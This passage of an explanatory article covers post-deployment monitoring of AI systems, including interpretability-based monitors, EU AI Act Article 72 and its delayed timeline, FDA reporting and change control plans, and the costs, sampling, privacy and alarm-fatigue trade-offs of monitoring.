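Monitors that examine a model's internal activity might shorten such delays. Jack Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that Anthropic already runs some monitors in production that are based on tools for translating internal activity into text. Lindsey adds that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

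### What the law requires

Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use. *EU AI Act · Article 72*, an unofficial guide, explains that the provider must use this data in its risk management, and that the duty is linked to the requirement to report serious incidents under Article 73. Providers normally have at most 15 days to report a serious incident, and less time if someone has died. Organisations that use a high-risk system must also monitor it.

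The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that define and govern high-risk systems. Article 72 depends on that definition, so in practice the monitoring duty will start with the later dates:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the AI Act |
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for official guidance on monitoring plans |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring |
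| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices |

Each provider's technical documentation will have to include a written monitoring plan. The European Commission will publish a voluntary template. The delay is partly due to missing technical standards. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). By October 2026, they had published one standard, on quality management.

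The new duties have gaps. A provider that has sold at least one unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, unless the design changes significantly. Providers could therefore avoid the duties by leaving an ageing design alone instead of making a major improvement. Article 72 also does not apply directly to cars, which have their own EU safety laws. For machinery, the Commission must add equivalent monitoring duties to the machinery rules by August 2028. European law on medical devices already requires manufacturers to monitor their products after sale.

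In the United States, manufacturers of medical devices, including AI devices, must report to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) if a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. They must also report malfunctions that would be likely to do so if they recurred. The usual deadline is 30 days after the manufacturer learns of the event. A slow loss of accuracy may never produce an event that anyone recognises as reportable.

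American law also addresses retraining. Since December 2022, the FDA has been able to approve a predetermined change control plan, which lists changes that a manufacturer may later make without a new application. In its guidance, which is not binding, the FDA recommends that the plan describe the changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their risks. Manufacturers can then make repairs faster, but only those they anticipated. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA also recommended plans for monitoring the performance of AI devices after release.

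### The case against heavy monitoring

Monitoring requires money and computing power. Ferreira and colleagues note that some checks run a network several times for each input, which can be too slow or use too much power for a vehicle. False alarms also make a system less useful, as when a car brakes for every object it senses. These drawbacks affect every user, even though most of the failures that monitoring prevents may be rare.

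A weekly count of outputs needs so little computation that it can cover every use, while more demanding checks can use a random sample. If a system with 10 million uses a day fails 300 times, a 1% sample will contain about three failures on an average day, and none on only about 5% of days. Reviewers would still have to recognise those failures among 100,000 sampled uses, so sampling works best when an automatic check or a later outcome can identify an error. A 1% sample also has a 99% chance of missing a single catastrophic failure.

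Logs can also expose private information, such as medical images or personal conversations. Storing only summaries reduces the risk, but investigators then cannot rerun the original inputs. Checking small groups can also require sensitive data. For example, an operator needs data on ethnicity to tell whether a system fails more often for an ethnic group. The 2026 regulation allows providers and users of AI systems to process such data to detect and correct bias, but only if other data, including artificial or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must restrict access to the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended.

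If most alarms are false, staff may start to ignore them, which is known as alarm fatigue. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) studied a widely used sepsis model in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. Across 38,455 hospital stays, the model raised alerts in 6,971, or 18%. Only about 12% of the patients with alerts had sepsis, and the model missed 67% of all patients with sepsis. A monitor that raises its own alarm for every unusual patient could worsen alarm fatigue among the same doctors and nurses.

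Operators can send different alarms to different people. A doctor needs to know immediately if the system cannot handle a patient, but an engineer can review a shift in the weekly count later. Operators can also require stronger evidence before raising an alarm where false alarms waste a lot of time or money and missed failures do little harm.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, objects that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and argues that the 2026 changes mainly bought time. The regulation does let providers design a monitoring plan to suit their own organisation instead of following a compulsory template. That flexibility lowers the burden, but it could also make plans harder to compare and let a provider meet the requirement on paper while tracking only average accuracy.
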